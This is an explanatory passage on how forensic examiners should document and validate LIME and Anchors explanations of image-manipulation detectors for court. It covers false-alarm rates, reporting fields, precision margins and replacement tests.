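Suppose a detector catches 95% of manipulated pictures and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones, and a tenth of the pictures an examiner receives are manipulated. Out of 1,000 pictures, the detector will flag 95 manipulated ones and 45 genuine ones, so about a third of its alarms will be wrong. Any of those 45 genuine pictures could come with an Anchors rule that has a precision of 0.97. The court needs to know the detector's error rates on similar material, which the explanation doesn't provide.

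### What a report would have to record

An examiner's report should identify the input file, the detector and the explanation software precisely enough for someone else to find the same versions. The table lists what else the report should contain.

| Record | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Output explained | The label and its score | The label and the cut-off score that produced it |
| Features | The words, calls or patches, and for images the segmentation algorithm and its settings | The same |
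| Replacement | What took the place of removed features | What took the place of features outside the rule |
| Sampling | Seed, number of copies, distance measure and kernel width | Seed, precision threshold, δ, tolerance and number of candidate rules kept per round |
| Result | All the weights, not only the ones on display | The full rule |
| Match with the detector | The detector's score, the linear model's score and R² | Precision on new copies, and coverage with a statement of what it is a share of |
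| Stability | How often each feature appears with other seeds | How often the same rule appears with other seeds |

The new copies matter because Anchors chose its rule based on how well it did on the old ones. If 970 of 1,000 new copies that satisfy the rule keep their label, the examiner can report a precision of 97%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. This margin accounts for sampling error but not for the choice of replacement.

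An examiner can also use LIME to find a feature and then test that feature directly. If LIME picks out three patches of a face, the examiner can replace them, record the detector's new score, and compare it with the scores after replacing three random patches of similar size. Another laboratory with the same detector can repeat this measurement, and a judge can follow it without understanding LIME's settings. The examiner should try several replacements, because Gowrisankar and Thing found that damaging a face can itself change a detector's verdict. Even a clear result would show only that the detector depends on those patches. To conclude that someone altered the face, the examiner would still have to rely on the detector's record with similar pictures and on their own inspection.
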